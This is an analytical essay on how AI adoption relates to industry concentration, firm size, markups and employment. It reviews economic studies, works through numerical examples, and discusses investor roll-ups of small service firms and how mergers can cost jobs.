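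Bessen (2020), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, attributes most of the growth in concentration since 1980 to proprietary systems, the software firms develop for their own use. American firms spend about $250 billion a year on this software, and the top four firms in each industry benefit most. Walmart, for example, built systems to track its supplies and stock on a scale that smaller shops probably couldn't match. If Bessen is right, AI that every firm can rent on the same terms should concentrate industries less than AI that a large firm builds for itself.

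Software also lets a company copy its best methods from one branch to all the others, as the pharmacy chain CVS did across 4,000 shops. In *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2023) call this "scale without mass", because sales grow faster than staff. They studied about 5,000 American firms and found that spending on information technology raised sales and concentration, especially for firms already large.

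The effect on jobs is less clear. In an article about an early version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang reported that an extra $60 of technology spending per worker was associated with $1 million more revenue and two more employees at the average firm. In the revised version, they describe the effects on employment as smaller and more ambiguous.

Earlier computers may have made firms smaller. *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (1994) found that investment in computers in American industries was followed by smaller firms on average, with the largest decreases after two to three years. Computers and AI can both make firms larger or smaller, and the net effect could have changed with the technology, so AI may not affect firm size in the same way as earlier software.

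### AI investment in the 2010s

*Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) measured AI investment by the share of a company's employees whose résumés showed AI skills. Among American listed companies outside the technology sector, those whose share rose by one standard deviation more between 2010 and 2018 had about 20% more growth in sales and 18% more in employment. The growth came two to three years after the investment, and firms that invested had not been growing unusually fast beforehand. To isolate the effect of AI, the paper also used firms' links to universities strong in AI, much as Hampole and colleagues did, and again found faster growth.

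Larger firms gained the most. Across 275 industries, a one standard deviation larger rise in AI investment was associated with a 1.4 to 2.2 percentage point increase in the top firm's share of sales. The lower estimate controls for other differences between industries and is only weakly significant. Census data that include private firms also show rising concentration between 2012 and 2017, though the measure of AI investment came only from listed companies.

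Among listed companies, industries that invested more in AI added both sales and employees, so concentration did not come with job losses in these industries. Firms seem to have grown by creating products, since those that invested more in AI registered about 13% more trademarks and 23% more product patents. They did not obtain more patents for production methods, and their sales per worker did not rise. An insurer that launches a new policy needs people to sell and administer it, but it may need fewer people if it processes its existing policies faster.

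More recent results suggest this may be changing. Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, describes a new study by Babina and others in which annual productivity growth was about one percentage point higher at firms that invested more in AI. According to a University of Maryland summary of what appears to be the same research, these gains occurred in 2018–2024 and built up over several years. If output per worker is now rising, the same growth in sales creates fewer jobs than it did in the 2010s.

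The mix of jobs can still change as firms grow. In a separate study of workforces, Babina and colleagues found that the share of middle managers fell at firms that invested in AI. The number of middle managers at those firms may nonetheless have risen.

### The link after 2019

*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) repeated the industry comparison with newer data. It measured AI adoption by the share of a firm's job advertisements that asked for AI skills, and compared growth in adoption with changes in concentration among listed companies. It also estimated markups, which measure how far prices exceed the cost of producing one more unit. The table shows the change associated with a rise in AI adoption that is larger by one standard deviation.

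| | 2010–2018 (88 industries) | 2019–2025 (86 industries) |
|---|---|---|
| Top firm's share of sales | +8.1 points | +0.1 points |
| HHI | +30% | +0.6% |
| Markup | +5.3% | +4.2% |

The later estimate for the top firm's share has a margin of error of roughly three points either way, which rules out an effect as large as the earlier one. The pattern is similar when the researchers include industries with fewer than five listed firms, but the 2010–2018 link between AI and markups disappears, so it is doubtful that AI was associated with higher markups throughout.

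The size of the early link with concentration is also uncertain. The 8.1-point estimate is about four to six times what Babina and colleagues found for the same years. The two studies cover different industries and measure AI differently, so one standard deviation doesn't represent the same amount of AI in both.

### Two opposing effects

Firooz and colleagues explain the change with a model in which firms pay a fixed cost to adopt AI. At first, only large, productive firms find this worthwhile. As AI improves or gets cheaper, these firms use more of it and gain market share, which the researchers call the AI-usage channel. But smaller firms also start adopting AI and win back some customers, which is the AI-adoption channel.

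Suppose an industry has one large firm with $40 million of sales and six small firms with $10 million each. Early AI raises sales by 25% at firms that use it, and better AI raises them by 50%. For simplicity, assume firms grow without taking sales from one another.

| | Large firm's sales | Small firms' total sales | Large firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $40 million | $60 million | 40% |
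| Large firm uses early AI | $50 million | $60 million | 45% |
| Large firm uses better AI | $60 million | $60 million | 50% |
| Three small firms adopt it too | $60 million | $75 million | 44% |
| All firms use it | $60 million | $90 million | 40% |

The large firm's share rises while it is the only one using AI and falls as the others adopt it. In the full model, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms have adopted AI. Concentration also rises and then falls when firms can improve AI with their own data, which should favour large firms.

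An industry could become less concentrated without its prices moving closer to cost, depending on why AI adoption spreads. If it spreads because AI gets better or cheaper, AI users' costs fall and the average markup keeps rising, even after concentration starts to fall. If it spreads because AI becomes easier to install, the average markup eventually falls too, as smaller firms with lower markups gain customers.

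Because about 18% of American firms now use AI, Firooz and colleagues expect further adoption to reduce concentration. That conclusion is fragile because their model, which they tried to match to the 18% figure, produces an adoption rate of 15.2%, almost exactly the level at which concentration peaks. The claim that the real economy has passed the peak therefore rests on a gap about as large as the model's error.

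The model doesn't fully explain the weak link since 2019 either. Adoption probably reached 15% only near the end of that period, so under the model, concentration should have kept rising with AI for most of it, though more slowly near the peak. The pandemic also changed which firms grew, and generative AI was widely available for only about half of the period.

The study is marked as an incomplete draft, and its comparisons are correlations. It also covers only listed companies, which leaves out most of the small adopters that, in the model, bring concentration down. If the largest listed firm loses sales to a private competitor, its share of listed companies' sales may not change.

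### Which firms use AI?

Large firms still use AI much more than small ones. In the Census survey that produced the 18% figure, Bonney and colleagues found that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, finance and professional services used it. Firms expected overall adoption to reach 22% within six months.

The gap appears even wider in job advertisements. Indeed Hiring Lab ranked American employers by how many vacancies they posted and counted how many had mentioned AI in at least one posting in 2025.

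| Employers, by number of vacancies | Share with a vacancy mentioning AI |
|---|---|
| Smallest third | 1.3% |
| Middle third | 2.0% |
| Largest third | 11.1% |
| Largest 1% | 49.9% |

About 1% of firms posted almost 90% of these vacancies. From 2018, the share of firms with such a vacancy quadrupled among the smallest third of firms and roughly doubled among the largest third. The smallest firms started at only 0.3%, so quadrupling added about one percentage point, and the percentage-point gap between the two groups still widened.

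This method exaggerates the gap, however, because a firm with more advertisements has more chances to mention AI. If every advertisement had a 1% chance of mentioning it, a firm with one advertisement would count as an adopter 1% of the time and a firm with 200 would count 87% of the time. The method can also miss firms that use AI but never advertise for AI skills, such as a small accounting firm that pays for a chatbot. Firooz and colleagues instead use the share of advertisements that mention AI, which adjusts for the number of advertisements but can still miss these firms.

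The 15% turning point is hard to interpret without knowing how adoption was measured, because estimates vary widely. The Indeed Hiring Lab counts 5.7% of firms as adopters in November 2025. Firooz and colleagues cite a survey of executives in four countries in which about 70% of firms used AI. Babina (2026) warns in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that measures capture different things, such as building AI and buying it, and can lead to different conclusions.

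### Could very small firms be multiplying unnoticed?

AI could also lead to many more tiny firms without much effect on concentration. Suppose five firms each have 18% of an industry's sales and ten small firms have 1% each. The HHI is 1,630. If 1,000 one-person businesses replace the ten small firms and share the same 10% of sales, the number of firms rises from 15 to 1,005, but the HHI falls only to about 1,620.

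The census data that Autor and colleagues used leave out the self-employed, so a consultant who works alone with AI agents would not appear in them. Business applications are more useful for spotting such firms, but they jumped in the United States in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, so AI didn't start that rise. Many applicants also never hire anyone or even begin trading. A better test would be whether firms without employees have grown faster since 2022 in work that AI does well, such as writing software, than in work it can't do, such as plumbing.

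The effect on middle-wage jobs depends on whose work these businesses replace. A bookkeeper who leaves an accounting firm to serve the same clients alone still does the same job but no longer appears in payroll statistics. If the bookkeeper uses AI to serve three times as many clients, two other bookkeepers may lose their jobs.

### Buying firms to run them with AI

Some investors are trying to consolidate service industries directly by buying small accounting, customer-service or IT-support firms, combining them and reorganising their work around AI. The American investment firms General Catalyst and Thrive have backed this strategy. Owning the firms means investors can impose the change and keep the whole saving, whereas a software company has to persuade each firm to change how it works and leaves much of the saving with that firm.

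Suppose an accounting firm earns $10 million a year in fees and has costs of $8 million. An investor buys it for six times its yearly profit, or $12 million. If AI then cuts costs by $1 million, profit rises to $3 million and the firm is worth $18 million at the same multiple. Because most of an accounting firm's costs are pay, much of that saving would have to come from spending less on staff. But the investor makes the same profit if the existing staff use the time they save to bring in another $1 million of fees, so we can't tell from the purchase price whether the investor plans to cut jobs.

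These purchases could transform an industry's workplaces while barely changing its concentration. If an investor buys 50 accounting firms that each have 0.1% of the market, the combined firm has 5% and the HHI rises by only about 25 points. Concentration could rise much more within a single town, where the investor might own three of the four firms that hire bookkeepers.

The buyers' announcements are weak evidence about staffing, because buyers want to promise savings to investors and security to employees. *The Economic Effects of Private Equity Buyouts* (Steven Davis, John Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2019) compared American companies bought by private equity firms with similar companies. Over two years, employment fell by 13% at companies that had been listed on the stock market but grew by 13% at those that were already private. The second result is more relevant here because most small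 service firms are private. But a company can also grow by buying other businesses, which adds no jobs to the economy, and the buyouts studied predate generative AI.

### Three ways a merger can cost jobs

A merged firm may need only one payroll department, which removes duplicate jobs. It may automate work that its predecessors did by hand. Or it may use its market power to raise prices, and then need fewer workers because it has lost some customers.

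Suppose two accounting firms merge. Between them they have 80 bookkeepers and 20 people in payroll, personnel and other support jobs.

| | Bookkeepers | Support staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| After combining support departments | 80 | 12 | 92 |
| After AI saves a quarter of bookkeeping time | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| After higher prices reduce the work by a tenth | 54 | 12 | 66 |

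The merged firm has 34 fewer jobs, 20 of them because of automation. The merger caused all 34 losses if neither firm could have afforded AI alone, but only the other 14 if both would have adopted it anyway. The industry may lose fewer jobs than the merged firm does, because customers the merged firm drives away can take their work to competitors, who may hire.

Each cause should leave different evidence. Cutting duplicate roles mainly removes support staff and their managers soon after the merger, even if neither firm uses AI. Automation removes people whose tasks the technology can do, including at firms that adopt it without merging. A firm with market power raises prices and produces less, so it also cuts jobs that AI can't do. A firm that dominates local hiring can also hold down pay, because its staff have few other places to work.

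In *Mergers and Acquisitions, Technological Change and Inequality*, Wenting Ma, Paige Ouimet and Elena Simintzi found that mergers in the United States were followed by a shift away from routine occupations and towards highly skilled ones. They attribute this to mergers speeding up the adoption of technology, because a larger firm can spread the cost over more output or raise the money more easily. This is the most direct evidence that consolidation can reduce middle-wage work, since routine jobs were concentrated in the middle of the pay scale. But firms may merge because they already plan to reorganise, and the study is about older technology. If small firms can rent AI cheaply, a merger should make less difference to whether they automate.

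Studies of AI and concentration can't yet show whether concentration is reducing middle-tier jobs today, because they don't track occupations. The model by Firooz and colleagues has only two kinds of worker, those with AI skills and those without. A firm in the model employs more people in total when it adopts AI, but the group without AI skills combines clerks, cleaners and managers. Hampole and colleagues did track occupations, and found that growth at AI-adopting firms slightly raised the share of employment in high-paid occupations.

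Firms report small effects so far. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), more than 80% of firms said that AI had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to add 0.5%. In NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, about 60% of firms expected no effect on employment, and only about 5% expected a cut of more than 5%.

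These forecasts are about each firm's own staff, so they could miss jobs lost at competitors whose customers an AI-using firm wins.
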